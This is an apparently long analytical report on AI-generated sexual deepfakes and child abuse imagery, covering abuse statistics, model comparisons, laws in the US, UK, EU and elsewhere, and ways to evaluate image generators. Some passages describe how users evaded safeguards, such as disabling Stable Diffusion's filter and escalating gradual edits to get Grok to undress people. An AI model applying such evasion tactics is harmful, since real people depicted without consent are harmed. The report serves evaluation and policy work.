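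The online safety company ActiveFence found that discussion threads about making AI intimate imagery of private individuals increased by 400% between 2022 and 2023. In September 2023, the websites of 34 services offering such images had more than 24 million visitors. The US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children received 4,700 reports involving generative AI in 2023 and 67,000 in 2024. These reports also cover other kinds of exploitation, such as grooming guides, and better reporting may explain some of the increase.

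These counts can't separate realism from ease of use or open release, because all three arrived within months of each other. OpenAI released DALL-E 2 in April 2022. Stability AI published the weights of Stable Diffusion in August, and in September a technique called DreamBooth let users adapt a model to one particular person from as few as three to five photographs. A more useful approach is to compare models that had some of these features but lacked others:

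| Model | Lifelike pictures? | Open weights? | Main protection | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 (April 2022) | Yes | No | Filters on training data, requests and outputs | No evidence of large-scale abuse of individuals |
| Stable Diffusion 1.x (August 2022) | Yes | Yes | An output filter that users could disable | Widespread abuse |
| Stable Diffusion 2.x (November 2022) | Yes | Yes | Developer removed explicit images from the training data | Very little explicit content |
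| Grok on X (December 2025) | Yes | No | Weak filters | Widespread abuse |

All four models could make lifelike pictures, but widespread abuse followed only two of them, so realism wasn't enough by itself. Open release wasn't enough either, as Stable Diffusion 2.x shows, and the Grok case shows it wasn't necessary. Stable Diffusion 1.x and Grok were alike in that little stopped people from using them to sexualise someone. Kamachee and colleagues similarly blame the surge in images mainly on a few models whose developers had trained them on pornographic material, released them openly and safeguarded them poorly.

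The contrast between the two versions of Stable Diffusion is less dramatic than it first appears. On a popular site for sharing models, searches for three explicit terms found at least 179,345 results for version 1 and 128 for version 2, a ratio of about 1,400 to 1. But version 2 was much less popular for everything else as well. The site had 37,075 explicit adaptations of version 1 and 186 of version 2, and the ratios of explicit to other adaptations were 0.49 and 0.20. That implies:

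version 1: 37,075 / 0.49 ≈ 75,700 other adaptations

version 2: 186 / 0.20 = 930 other adaptations

Version 1 also had about 80 times as many non-explicit adaptations as version 2. The ratio of explicit to non-explicit adaptations was only about two and a half times as high for version 1. Some users said people had abandoned version 2 because it couldn't make explicit pictures, so the filtering may also explain part of its unpopularity. The searches counted all explicit content, and many of the pictures may not have shown a real person.

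A bigger gap in the comparison is that none of the four models was easy to use but limited to crude pictures, so we can't tell from it whether a surge could have happened without realism. The Telegram bot that people were already using in 2020 suggests that an easy tool could attract many users before the 2022 generators existed, although its pictures may have been realistic enough to convince them.

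The targets of image abuse changed more because the tools became easier to use than because the pictures became more realistic. At first, people who misused Stable Diffusion mostly made pictures of celebrities. DreamBooth and the apps that followed made it possible to target anyone with a few photographs online, and they would have put classmates and colleagues at risk even if the pictures had looked no better.

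Small obstacles may also deter people who are less determined than the worst offenders. Kamachee and colleagues compare this to piracy, where removing links to pirated material from search results increased legal sales by 11–14%, even though people could still find the material if they tried. Many people who make fake nudes are teenagers, and a teenager acting on a whim may give up sooner than a committed film pirate.

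Video now seems to be following the same course. In a comparison of ten families of open video models, Alibaba's Wan 2.x accounted for 40% of the search results on three sexually explicit Reddit forums but only 16% on three ordinary ones. The comparison didn't include realism ratings, so Wan 2.x may have been popular for its quality, its weak filtering or the ease of adapting it. None of the ten seemed to attract mainly cartoon-style sexual videos, which weakly suggests that users want realism. Most likely, realism increased demand for these tools, while ease of use and missing safeguards determined which ones people abused.

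### AI-generated child sexual abuse material

People who work against child sexual abuse put particular weight on realism. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) identified 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, compared with 13 in 2024. Its analysts could easily recognise the early videos by their flickering and jerky movement, but now consider realistic video commonplace. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the foundation also found 6,310 still images in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025.

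Realism affects these counts as well as the abuse itself. The 2025 figure covers videos that showed realistic abuse. If the 2024 figure does too, the comparison could exaggerate the increase, because part of it could come from videos becoming realistic enough to count rather than from people making more of them. But analysts record material as AI-generated only when its source or metadata indicates this, so they may file the most convincing fakes as genuine, which would hide some of the increase.

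Offenders value realism, but avoiding arrest apparently matters more to them than having the best generator. On the forums that IWF monitors, users praise lifelike material and admire the people who make it. Yet they prefer open models to commercial services, which they fear could identify them, even though IWF estimates that open models are several months behind.

Some of the harm to children doesn't require anyone to be fooled. Offenders have trained models on images of known survivors, including a woman the IWF calls Olivia, who is now in her twenties and has no way to stop people from making new images of her. The people making these images know they are synthetic. *Harm without limits* quotes a girl whose classmates made fake nudes of her when she was 14. She said the picture carried "the same shame and the same guilt" as a real photograph, even though it wasn't her body.

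For these children, it may matter more whether people can recognise them than whether the image looks like a photograph. In a 2017 survey of survivors of child sexual abuse imagery by the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, nearly 70% constantly feared that someone who had seen the images would recognise them, and 30% said this had happened. Those images predate today's generators, but a synthetic image could cause the same fear if it resembled the survivor closely enough. Realism could still add to the harm. Megan, a survivor, worries that altered images might give "the false impression" that the abuse hadn't harmed her, which viewers would believe only if they thought the images were genuine.

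It is less clear whether realistic synthetic material makes its users more likely to abuse children. IWF cites a 2021 survey of 5,171 people in which 44% said that viewing child sexual abuse material had made them think about seeking contact with children. But the survey predates current generators, didn't compare lifelike images with drawings, and can't show that viewing the material caused the thoughts.

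Some philosophers have suggested that sexual material made without any child could give people with a sexual interest in children an alternative to abusing one. On that view, greater realism might be useful, because it would make the substitute more acceptable to them. Ó Ciardha and colleagues reject this argument as applied to existing AI material, because much of it depicts real children, some widely used models were trained partly on abuse images, and people use the material in private, where nobody can supervise its effects. They leave open whether some carefully controlled material that neither depicts real children nor draws on images of them could have a role in treatment. But their objections would apply to crude AI images of real children as well as lifelike ones, so they don't show how realism itself affects the risk of offending.

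### Effects on investigations

Realism most clearly adds to harm when the police are trying to find a child. Investigators who see an unknown child in an image have to assume that the child exists and may be in danger, so a realistic synthetic image can lead them to search for a child who does not exist. They may also dismiss an image of a real child as synthetic. IWF says its experts can recognise some AI images only because they know the victims and know that the event shown never happened.

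The quality of the fakes matters so much here because police spend far longer on fakes they can't recognise. Suppose a unit receives 100 genuine images that need five hours' work each, and 100 synthetic ones. If an officer can recognise each synthetic image in three minutes, the fakes add five hours to a workload of 500. If nobody can tell them apart, they add another 500 hours, and a child who needs help may wait twice as long.

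Both IWF and Ó Ciardha and colleagues argue that such delays are a serious danger, but neither measures how many hours investigators lose or how many children they find late. To predict these delays, an evaluator would have to test trained examiners with access to the original files, since ordinary viewers might be far easier to fool. Unclear reports from technology platforms also add to the work. They don't always state whether AI made or altered an image, even when the platform may have some indication, and clearer reports would save time however realistic the fakes became.

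Convincing fakes can also help people deny genuine evidence. A defendant may claim that a real recording of abuse came from an AI model, a tactic known as the "deepfake defence". IWF says such arguments are still limited in cases involving AI abuse material. The defendant only has to persuade a court that someone could have faked the recording, and can do this without making a fake. Every realistic generator adds a little to that doubt, so it would be hard to attribute the harm to any one model.

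AI also makes perpetrators harder to trace, but this depends much less on realism. *Traces of Abuse* (Wyss, Turk and colleagues, 2026) compares the clues in four scenarios of image-based sexual abuse, before and after generative AI. In one, Mallory secretly films sex with Alice and publishes the video after they separate. The flat they shared, Mallory's tattoos and the file's metadata all point to Mallory. If Mallory instead makes a fake from Alice's public photographs, those clues disappear, and anyone with an internet connection becomes a possible suspect.

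A blackmailer who needs a genuine picture has to talk to the victim for long enough to get one, often on more than one platform, and may leave clues for investigators. Someone who can fabricate the picture with AI can go straight to the threat. AI also lets voyeurs make images from a social media photograph instead of going near the victim with a camera. But AI changes little for people who send unwanted sexual pictures to strangers, because the most useful clues come from how they sent the pictures.

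AI tools create new evidence, such as payment records and uploaded photographs, but investigators usually need to identify a suspect before they can get it. This makes the evidence more useful for proving a case than for starting one.

Wyss and colleagues expect perpetrators to gain a further advantage as AI becomes "more realistic and user-friendly". In their scenarios, however, the clues disappear because Mallory can start from an ordinary photograph. A clumsy fake would hide the flat and the tattoos just as well as a perfect one. The scenarios are illustrations, not case data, and concern image abuse in general, so they can't show how many investigations fail for this reason.

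### The harms compared

The last column of the table below rates the evidence about realism's effect on each harm. That evidence can be weak even where the harm itself is beyond doubt.

| Harm | Must a viewer be deceived? | Does realism plausibly worsen it? | How strong is the evidence on realism? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonation fraud | Yes, the person who pays or hires | Yes | Moderate: cloned voices often fool listeners, but loss figures don't isolate them |
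| Forged evidence | Yes, a court or official | Yes | Weak: individual cases |
| False news | Usually | Somewhat | Moderate: in experiments, video often deceives no more people than text |
| Sexual extortion | No, but the victim must fear exposure | Yes, if the victim expects others to believe the image | Weak: no comparison of good and bad fakes |
| Distress at a sexual fake of oneself | No | Possibly, if it looks like one's own body | Weak: victims' accounts and a psychological theory |
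| Damage to reputation | No | Unclear | Weak: no experiment has varied technical quality alone |
| Use of a real child's likeness | No | Possibly, though recognisability may matter more | Weak: survivors' accounts |
| Searches for children who may not exist | Yes, the investigator | Yes, strongly | Moderate: experts agree on the mechanism, but nobody has measured the delays |
| Denial of genuine evidence | Yes, about a real recording | Yes, as people learn what AI can do | Weak: few cases so far |
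| Loss of clues to the perpetrator | No | Little | Weak: illustrative scenarios |
| Encouragement of further offending | No | Unclear | Weak: surveys that didn't compare levels of realism |

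## Do laws and labelling rules also depend on realism?

Many laws against fake sexual images apply only if the image looks real. That limit can be reasonable even if crude images do serious harm, because a law that bans pictures has to leave room for satire and art.

The wording of laws and company policies affects measurement because evaluators often take their categories of forbidden output from them, as OpenAI did for ChatGPT Images 2.0. Developers need to know whether their models produce illegal output, but a test that copies a legal definition covering only realistic images will leave out crude ones. Readers may then take the omission as evidence that crude images are harmless.

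Three hypothetical images of the same woman, all without her consent, help to compare the laws. The first is a lifelike fake nude labelled as AI-generated, the second is a clumsy composite of her real face and someone else's naked body, and the third is a cartoon of her naked. She is an adult, because separate rules cover sexual images of children.

### The United States

The U.S. *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) makes it a crime to knowingly publish a "digital forgery" of someone online. The term means an intimate image of an identifiable person, made with software or other technology, that a reasonable person viewing it as a whole would find "indistinguishable from an authentic visual depiction". If the person depicted is an adult, prosecutors must also show that the person did not consent, that the person had not voluntarily exposed what the image shows in a public or commercial setting, that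 what it shows is not a matter of public concern, and that the publisher intended or caused harm. The harm can be psychological, financial or reputational. The maximum sentence is two years in prison.

The cartoon is plainly not a digital forgery. Neither is the composite if a reasonable person can see where the images were joined, even if the publisher set out to humiliate the woman and succeeded. Congress recognised psychological harm, but a court considers it only if the image looks authentic. An evaluation that counts an output as harmful only if it is realistic works the same way.

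The labelled picture is harder to classify. If the label is in a caption, the image itself still looks authentic. If the label runs across the woman's body in large letters, a defendant could argue that anyone viewing the picture as a whole would know it was fake. A prosecutor could reply that the body looks just as real with words on it, and the definition doesn't settle which of them is right.

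The Act also requires platforms to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person in it. For this duty, Congress used the broader term "intimate visual depiction" instead of "digital forgery", so the realism test doesn't obviously apply. The Federal Trade Commission enforces the duty, and its *Take It Down Act enforcement starts now* (2026) describes the duty as covering images "real or fake". The woman could therefore probably have the composite removed even though its publisher had not committed the forgery offence. It is less clear whether she could have the cartoon removed.

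Both parts of the Act concern people who publish images and platforms that host them. The Act gives companies that make image generators a definition but no standard for the generators themselves.

### England and Wales, South Korea and Australia

In 2022 the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, recommended that the offence of sharing intimate images should include altered and fabricated ones. Its recommendations, reproduced by barnoldlaw (2022), covered images made "by digital or non-digital means" if they appeared to be intimate images of a person, so one made with scissors and glue would also count. The commission advised against making it a crime simply to create such an image.

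The *Sexual Offences Act 2003* now makes it an offence to share, without consent, a photograph or film that "shows, or appears to show" someone in an intimate state. It treats any image that "appears to be a photograph or film" as a photograph, however it was made.

Parliament later went further than the commission had advised. Part 7 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 created offences of making or requesting a "purported intimate image" of an adult without consent. The image must appear "to be, or to include, a photograph or film of the person". Prosecutors don't have to prove a motive, any harm, or that anyone believed the image was real, though proving a reasonable excuse is a defence.

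This test concerns what kind of picture the image appears to be. The labelled nude still looks like a photograph, so the label probably makes no difference. The composite probably counts too, because it includes a photograph of the woman's face, but the cartoon doesn't. Because only the newer offences contain the words "or to include", a picture with a photographed face on a drawn body could be illegal to create but not to share, unless a court reads the sharing offence broadly.

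Since June 29, 2026, it has also been a crime to make or supply a tool for creating purported intimate images, with a maximum sentence of three years in prison. The offence uses the same definition of these images, so it would not cover a tool that could draw only cartoons. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* gives a defence to anyone who took all reasonable steps to prevent people from using the tool without the depicted person's consent.

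Parliament doesn't always require deception. Another offence in the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which has no start date yet, covers sharing a photograph of someone that has, or appears to have, semen on or near it. The original photograph may be an ordinary portrait, and nobody who sees the result will form a false belief about what the person did. The offence requires only that the person did not consent and that the image is a photograph or looks like one.

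*Criminal Justice (Sentencing etc) Bill* (Bailie, 2026), a briefing for the Northern Ireland Assembly, describes South Korea's law on sexual deepfakes as one of the most comprehensive. Creating one can bring seven years in prison, and possessing, buying, saving or watching one can bring three. The offence covers editing or compositing a person's face, body or voice, against that person's will, in a form that could arouse sexual desire or shame. A clumsy composite can shame someone as much as a perfect one, and labelling it doesn't remove the shame. The offence may not cover the cartoon, because its maker drew the woman instead of editing a picture of her.

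In Australia, sending sexual deepfakes is a federal offence with a maximum of six years in prison, or seven if the sender also created or altered the material. The offence applies to material that depicts or appears to depict an adult, whether or not it was made with technology. New South Wales has also made it an offence to create intimate images of a "simulated person" without the consent of the real person whom, in Bailie's summary, the image is "meant to represent". That wording concerns identity, and a crude picture can be meant to represent someone as clearly as a lifelike one.

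Summaries of foreign laws can be misleading about whether realism matters. Bailie describes deepfakes as creations intended to appear authentic, so a reader told that a country has banned "sexually explicit deepfakes" can't tell whether the ban covers crude ones.

### The European Union's ban on nudification tools

EU Directive 2024/1385, on violence against women, gives member states until June 2027 to criminalise publicly sharing manipulated material that makes a person appear to be engaged in sexually explicit activity, if the person did not consent and serious harm is likely. This wording may not cover a picture that shows nudity but no sexual activity. Whether it covers a crude fake will depend on how national legislators and courts interpret "appear". The directive sets minimum standards, so countries may pass stricter laws.

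The EU has since regulated the tools as well. Its ban on nudification apps took effect on December 2, 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The Commission had not originally proposed a ban. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the Council, which represents national governments, and the European Parliament both added it during negotiations. Parliament's draft, which Slaughter and May's *AI Omnibus update* (2026) quotes, already covered only "realistic images or videos".

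The final text, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), kept that word. It bans AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or showing the person in sexually explicit activities, without explicit consent. A company breaks the ban if it sells a tool for that purpose, or if its system foreseeably and reproducibly makes such images and lacks reasonable safeguards. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, though smaller companies face the lower of the two, according to Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026).

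The explanatory part of the law describes "realistic" as showing the person's face, voice or body "in a credible real-life manner". The setting needn't be believable, and the body needn't match the person's own. "Cartoonish or physically impossible" bodies don't count as realistic.

This test concerns whether a picture looks lifelike, not whether it deceives. The labelled nude counts because a label doesn't make the body look less real. A flawlessly rendered nude image of a judge presiding in open court also counts, but its absurd scene would earn it a low score on the realism scale that Giakoumoglou and colleagues used. A developer who used that scale to check compliance with the EU ban would miss some prohibited pictures.

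The composite is a less certain case. Its face and body both come from real photographs, and only the join looks wrong. But if the head sits at an impossible angle, a company could argue that the body is physically impossible, and it could make the same argument about a nude with seven fingers on one hand. Regulators are unlikely to want to excuse a tool because it makes anatomical errors, but the wording leaves room for the argument.

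Even lifelike pictures fall outside the ban if they don't reveal intimate parts, which would exclude many of the bikini pictures that Grok made in January. Soares (2026), in *EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers, but Enforcement Remains Unclear*, cites the researcher Silvia Semenzin's example that some Muslim women may experience an AI image that removes their hijab as a serious violation, although nothing in it is sexually explicit. Enforcement is also uneven. The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reports that 81 members of the European Parliament had warned a week earlier that Belgium, Austria and Croatia lacked a proper framework to enforce the ban.

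The table shows how the main rules apply to the three pictures, assuming that any other conditions, such as intent to harm, are met. The answer for the EU ban is about a tool that makes such pictures. All the answers are interpretations of the rules' wording, and courts could disagree.

| Rule | Lifelike nude with a label | Clumsy composite | Cartoon |
|---|---|---|---|
| US offence of publishing a digital forgery | Yes, unless the label itself makes the image distinguishable | No | No |
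| US duty to remove images | Yes | Probably | Unclear |
| Offence of creating an image in England and Wales | Probably | Probably | No |
| South Korean offence | Yes | Probably | Unclear |
| Australian federal offence | Yes | Probably | Unclear |
| EU ban on nudification tools | Yes | Unclear | No |

### Labels and provenance

Labelling rules deal with deception directly. The EU's AI Act defines a deep fake as AI-made or AI-altered content that resembles existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. Professional users who make such content generally have to disclose that it is artificial. The duty doesn't cover a crude fake that could fool nobody, because it doesn't meet this definition. That makes sense for a disclosure rule, since viewers of an obvious fake already know it is artificial.

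A separate rule requires companies that provide generators to mark synthetic output in a form that software can read, whether or not the output looks real. Jarovsky explains that the grace period for systems already on the market before August 2, 2026, ended on December 2. These marks are a form of provenance information, which records a file's origin and edits. They can help a platform recognise a fake or an investigator trace the tool that made it. But a generator could produce fake nudes and still comply with the rule, as long as it marked them.

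Ding and Suresh (2025), in *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem*, argue that labels and detection suit harms that depend on deception, such as election disinformation and fraud with cloned voices. They think these measures can also help platforms moderate sexual fakes and hold people accountable. They object to rules that go no further, because such rules are based on the mistaken assumption that a noticeably fake sexual image is no longer harmful enough to regulate. They quote a deepfake creator who made the same assumption, reasoning that a picture could not harm a woman because she could simply say it was fake.

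The "ecosystem" in the paper's title consists of freely available face-swapping models, about 200 "nudifying" programs that let people without technical skills use them, and more than 1,700 paid services that make fakes to order. Viewers can often tell that the images are fake. Many tools also add a watermark or a label such as "AI-generated", and some people who share the images add a caption saying that the images don't show the real person. A rule that required only disclosure would therefore require what many people who make or share these images already do.

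To test current policy, Ding and Suresh examined whether each recommendation in a 2024 report by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content*, would work on the tools they had described. They took the report to represent accepted practice. They found three gaps by analysing the document, without running an experiment.

- **Transparency:** NIST's general measures for synthetic content concern provenance, detection and labels. These don't address the harm of an image that viewers already know is fake.
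- **Adults and children:** NIST groups sexual images of adults with child sexual abuse material, but some of its methods work better for the latter. Developers can remove known abuse images of children from training data by checking them against existing databases. Such a database is harder to build for adults, because an image doesn't show whether the person in it consented.
- **Type of tool:** NIST recommends blocking certain keywords and testing models with hostile prompts. A "nudifying" program may need only a photograph, which leaves no prompt to block or test.

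Ding and Suresh trace the third gap to an assumption that the technology is trustworthy and only some users are malicious. That may be true of a general image generator, but not of a program that its developer built to undress people. They also point out that removing images after publication leaves the work to the people depicted, some of whom are unwilling or unable to report the abuse.

NIST's report also covers filtering a model's training data, inputs and outputs, and recording digital fingerprints of confirmed abusive images so that platforms can find copies. These measures apply whether or not an image deceives anyone, so the first gap is more in NIST's general approach to synthetic content than in its section on intimate images.

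The evidence that these images look fake is also indirect. Ding and Suresh infer it partly from the small datasets behind older face-swapping models and did not show the pictures to viewers. Newer tools may produce more realistic images. To show that labels don't solve the problem, the paper cites Kugler and Pace's label experiment, which concerns onlookers' judgments. But Ding and Suresh's main argument doesn't depend on how many of the images are crude, because even a minority of visibly fake images would be a problem for a policy that treats disclosure as the solution.

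### Reasons for a realism test

People should be able to know in advance what a criminal law forbids, and a realism test makes this fairly clear to anyone who draws. A cartoonist can be confident that no reasonable person will mistake a cartoon for a photograph, and doesn't have to guess whether a jury will understand the joke.

The test is less clear for images that look nearly real. In the study by Giakoumoglou and colleagues, annotators agreed far less about whether a picture was realistic than about whether it was sexual. Jurors could easily disagree about whether a nude image with slightly waxy skin is indistinguishable from a photograph.

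A realism test also protects expression that may offend people. A drawing of a naked president can be sexual, humiliating and made without consent, and still be political criticism. In *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988), the US Supreme Court ruled that the preacher Jerry Falwell could not collect damages for emotional distress over a parody advertisement about drunken sex with his mother. Readers could not reasonably have taken the parody as fact. The ruling concerned public figures, so it doesn't establish that someone may humiliate a classmate in the same way.

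Clear limits matter for removal rules too. The Take It Down Act shields platforms that remove an image in good faith, even if the image turns out to be lawful, so a platform with 48 hours to decide may find it safer to delete a satirical picture than to leave it up.

The European Parliament and Council acknowledged that their ban interferes with freedom of expression, and cited its restriction to realistic depictions of identifiable people as one of the features that make the interference proportionate. Their account of the harm is much broader, and refers to dignity, autonomy, private life and lasting psychological damage. None of these harms requires a viewer to believe the image is real. Michael McNamara, who helped lead the negotiations for Parliament, said in the European Parliament's *AI Act* announcement that the tools served to humiliate, degrade and objectify people.

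The word "realistic" in the EU ban reflects a compromise between preventing harm and protecting expression, not a finding that unrealistic images are harmless. An evaluator who copies the word into a harm test is relying on a compromise that wasn't designed to measure harm.

### Identity and consent instead of realism

A law could instead depend on whether people can identify the person depicted and whether that person consented. It would cover both the labelled nude and the composite, without anyone having to judge how convincing they looked. But it would also cover the cartoon and the drawing of the president, since politicians rarely consent to caricature. A test based only on identity and consent would therefore ban a good deal of satire and art.

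Exceptions could solve part of this problem. Suppose Congress removed the words about authentic appearance from the Take It Down Act's forgery offence but kept its other conditions. The drawing of the president would probably remain legal because it comments on a matter of public concern. Someone who published a crude composite to humiliate a colleague would have no such protection. The T-shirts that Luca had printed with sexual fakes of his friends would be harder to judge. If he posted pictures of the shirts online, the case might depend on whether the friend shown on the shirt had suffered harm or found it funny.

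It is harder to predict whether these exceptions apply than whether an image would meet a realism test. An artist can see that a drawing doesn't look like a photograph, but may not learn until the trial whether a court considers it a matter of public concern. The reasonable-excuse defence in England and Wales is also hard to predict. The law there takes a middle course by requiring that an image appear to include a photograph, which excludes drawings but probably covers crude composites. A satirist who pastes a minister's face onto a naked body would still have to rely on the defence.

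Identity and consent can also be hard to prove. According to Soares, the EU ban uses the definition of identifiability in European data protection law, under which a name, location or online identifier can be enough to identify someone. A crude picture with a classmate's name on it could meet that test even if the face didn't resemble the classmate. But Belén Luna Sanz, a campaigner for women's and digital rights, warned that requiring victims to be identifiable makes it harder for them to get protection. Semenzin argued that whoever makes or shares an image should have to prove consent, so that the person depicted doesn't have to prove its absence.

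An evaluator can use identity and consent as criteria more freely than a legislator can, because counting a crude fake in a test doesn't expose anyone to criminal penalties. But if a developer then blocks every image of that kind, it will block satire as well as abuse.

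## What could evaluations measure besides realism?

Evaluators could measure whether people can recognise the person in a picture, whether the model carries out degrading requests, how easily a novice can make and spread such pictures, and how often people abuse the model after release. Each measure leaves out something the others cover, so evaluators would need several. No published test appears to show that any combination predicts harm to the people depicted better than realism does.

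### Whether people can recognise the person

A fake nude harms a person much less if nobody can connect it to them than if it carries their face or name. Software can measure part of how identifiable the person is. Qiwei and colleagues used a face-recognition program, ArcFace, to compare each edited picture with the original photograph. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 is an exact match, pictures with no protection against editing averaged 0.60.

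With a protection method called PhotoGuard, the average fell to 0.10, a possible sign that the method had hidden people's identities, but the nudity score rose from 1.02 to 1.34 out of 2. Qiwei and colleagues don't count a distorted face as protection, because the abuser still has the original photograph and can paste the face back on.

Face-recognition software also compares only faces, while a friend may recognise a tattoo or a bedroom, or see a name in the caption. Testers could instead teach volunteers to recognise invented people from ordinary clothed photographs, then check whether they recognise them in the edited pictures. This would be slower than using software, but closer to how pupils would recognise a classmate.

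Testers have to use invented faces because they can't ethically undress real people in images. Qiwei and colleagues ruled out real photographs even with consent, since the procedure could still harm the person shown. Instead, they invented adult men and women of 27 nationalities.

Testers can use invented subjects to find out what a model will do, but not to measure harm, because no real person is affected. They also can't use invented subjects to check whether a filter that protects particular real people works, because an invented subject doesn't match anyone the filter protects.

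Testers need varied subjects because a tool may work on only some people. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) mentions that the 2019 app DeepNude could not make nudes of men, because its developer had trained it only on pictures of women. A tester who tried it only on men would have called it harmless.

### Whether the model complies

A compliance test counts how many degrading requests a model carries out, however badly. Outsiders can run this test on any model they can use.

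A model's compliance rate depends on which requests the tester sends. A model may refuse to make someone naked but agree to shorten a skirt, change a pose and then make a shirt transparent. Fontana and colleagues found that people who abused Grok mostly asked for gradual edits like these, so a good test would use whole conversations as well as single blunt requests. Even then, the compliance rate doesn't measure how many people will make such requests.

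Testers can't ask a model for sexual images of children and count the results, because possessing such material is illegal. They could send written requests to the filter with the generator disconnected, so no image is produced. They could also check separately whether a model can make sexual images of adults and ordinary images of children. If it can do both, it is safer to assume that it can combine them. The first test misses failures that occur after the filter, and the assumption behind the second may be wrong for a particular model. Testers would still need legal advice, since laws differ between countries.

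Checking the training data is not enough. Ding and colleagues cite research showing that models can generate child sexual abuse material even after developers have filtered that data.

### FVH-Bench

*FVH-Bench*, from October 2026, goes beyond compliance and scores what an image could help someone do, a risk it calls "functional visual harm". One example is a cheerful cartoon poster that gives children unsafe advice about medicine. The poster is clearly not a photograph and contains no nudity or gore, so a realism score and an ordinary content filter would both miss the danger. The cartoon style may even make a child more likely to follow the advice.

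The benchmark covers five harmful functions:

- helping someone carry out a harmful action;
- fabricating evidence;
- simulating an app or conversation;
- imitating an authority;
- packaging a harmful message persuasively.

It also covers ten subject areas, including fraud, medical misinformation, harassment and sexual exploitation. The researchers started with 750 candidate requests, which AI agents helped write and check. Five people then reviewed each remaining request, and at least four had to approve it. The final set contains 669 requests.

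The researchers sent these requests to 11 image generators, which refused 2.45% of them on average. Wan 2.7 Image refused least often, at 0.45%, and GPT Image 2 most often, at 5.38%. Three AI judges then scored each picture from 1 to 5 on two measures. "Target harm realization" is how fully the picture shows the requested harmful content, and "harmful artifact usability" is how well it would serve its harmful purpose. The generators averaged 4.46 for realization and about 3.9 for usability. On a sample of 300 pictures, the judges' scores closely followed human ratings, with rank correlations between 0.89 and 0.94.

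The two scores can differ for the same picture. A forged laboratory report may include every false result the user wanted but contradict itself so badly that no official would accept it. Fabricated evidence had the lowest average usability of the five functions, at 3.57, and persuasive packaging had the highest, at 4.09.

Refusals and picture scores can also rank the generators differently. GPT Image 2 refused the most requests, so it looks safest by that measure. But when it did produce a picture, the picture scored above 4 for realization 94.6% of the time, compared with 16.6% for Wan 2.7 Image. Ignoring technical failures, the share of all requests that led to such a picture was roughly:

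GPT Image 2: (1 − 0.054) × 0.946 ≈ 90%

Wan 2.7 Image: (1 − 0.005) × 0.166 ≈ 17%

Wan 2.7 Image did worse mainly because it was less able to make what people asked for. A more capable version with the same filters could be much more dangerous.

*FVH-Bench* still has judges consider how credible a picture looks when its purpose requires credibility, as with a forged certificate. A guide to a dangerous procedure can score highly even if it is a rough drawing, and a label saying that AI made it doesn't by itself lower the score. This is better than applying one realism cut-off to every kind of harm.

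But usability still misses humiliation, because degrading the person shown is not one of the five functions. Suppose a pupil makes a crude sexual picture of a classmate. The closest function is probably persuasive packaging, so the judges would assess how well the picture promotes a message. They also have to imagine an ordinary viewer with no extra context, but the picture hurts the classmate because its viewers know her. The picture could score 1 or 2 and still cause her months of distress.

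A sixth function could measure degradation. Judges would assess whether people who know the person pictured would recognise them, and whether the picture sexualises or demeans them. A clumsy composite could then score 5 for degradation.

Most of the benchmark concerns things like guides, records and posters, so the 2.45% refusal rate also doesn't show how often the generators refuse requests to undress someone. They may refuse nudes far more often.

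### Scoring the request instead of the picture

An evaluator can score the user's request instead of the output. Hugging Face's *Model Card for NCII-Light-Guard v0.1* describes a small classifier that reads an editing instruction and estimates the risk that it would sexualise a real person. It gives "skirt riding up the thigh" a score of 0.67 out of 1. The classifier never receives a picture, so image quality can't affect the score.

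A developer can run the classifier on every request at little cost. Anyone with access to a service's records could also use it to estimate how often people attempt abuse, including failed attempts.

But the classifier can't determine whether the photograph shows the user, a stranger or a child, or whether anyone has consented. It works mainly in English, and its results differ significantly by gender. It classifies a change of clothing as safe if it doesn't meaningfully affect nudity, so it would probably allow a request to remove a woman's hijab.

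The training examples may not match real abuse either. Several large open models refused to write examples, so the developers used Cursor Grok 4.5 to write 1,000. People who abuse an editor may phrase their requests differently.

Hugging Face reports an F1 score of about 0.92 on 971 test requests, 70 of which were risky. F1 combines missed cases and false alarms:

F1 = 2 × correct alarms / (2 × correct alarms + false alarms + misses)

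One result that fits is 64 correct alarms, 6 misses and 5 false alarms, since 128 / 139 ≈ 0.92. That looks excellent, but the usefulness of an alarm depends on how common abuse is. The table applies those error rates to a million requests:

| Share of requests that are abusive | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 27,400 | 5,400 | 84% |
| 0.1% | 900 | 5,500 | 14% |

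The abuse rate in the first row is close to the rate that Fontana and colleagues found in Grok's image conversations. The second row might describe an editor that people mostly use for holiday photographs. If that editor blocked every flagged request, six out of seven blocked requests would be harmless. They might come from a swimwear shop, a medical illustrator or someone retouching a picture of themselves.

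An evaluation should therefore count the legitimate requests that a safeguard blocks as well as the abusive ones it lets through. *FVH-Bench* measured both kinds of error for software that checks finished pictures. The best detector recognised 90.8% of 500 harmful pictures and wrongly flagged none of 200 harmless ones. With a sample of 200, though, the true rate of false alarms could still be as high as about 1.5%. The harmless pictures were also items such as everyday guides and notices, which are easier to clear than a satirical cartoon or an underwear advertisement.

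### Time, skill and reach

Testers can measure how much time and money novices spend, as in an uplift test. They can also count how many photographs of the target a tool needs. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of the message board 4chan, reports that people can use image models to depict a particular person with as few as 20 photographs. Many "nudify" apps need only one, which puts far more people at risk.

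Laboratory volunteers may find the task harder than abusers do, because abusers can get help. Ding and colleagues describe online communities that teach newcomers to make deepfakes. One on Reddit had more than 90,000 subscribers, and when Reddit banned it in February 2018, many of them moved to MrDeepFakes, which also offered technical advice. Testers could allow for this by giving some volunteers the kind of instructions these forums provide.

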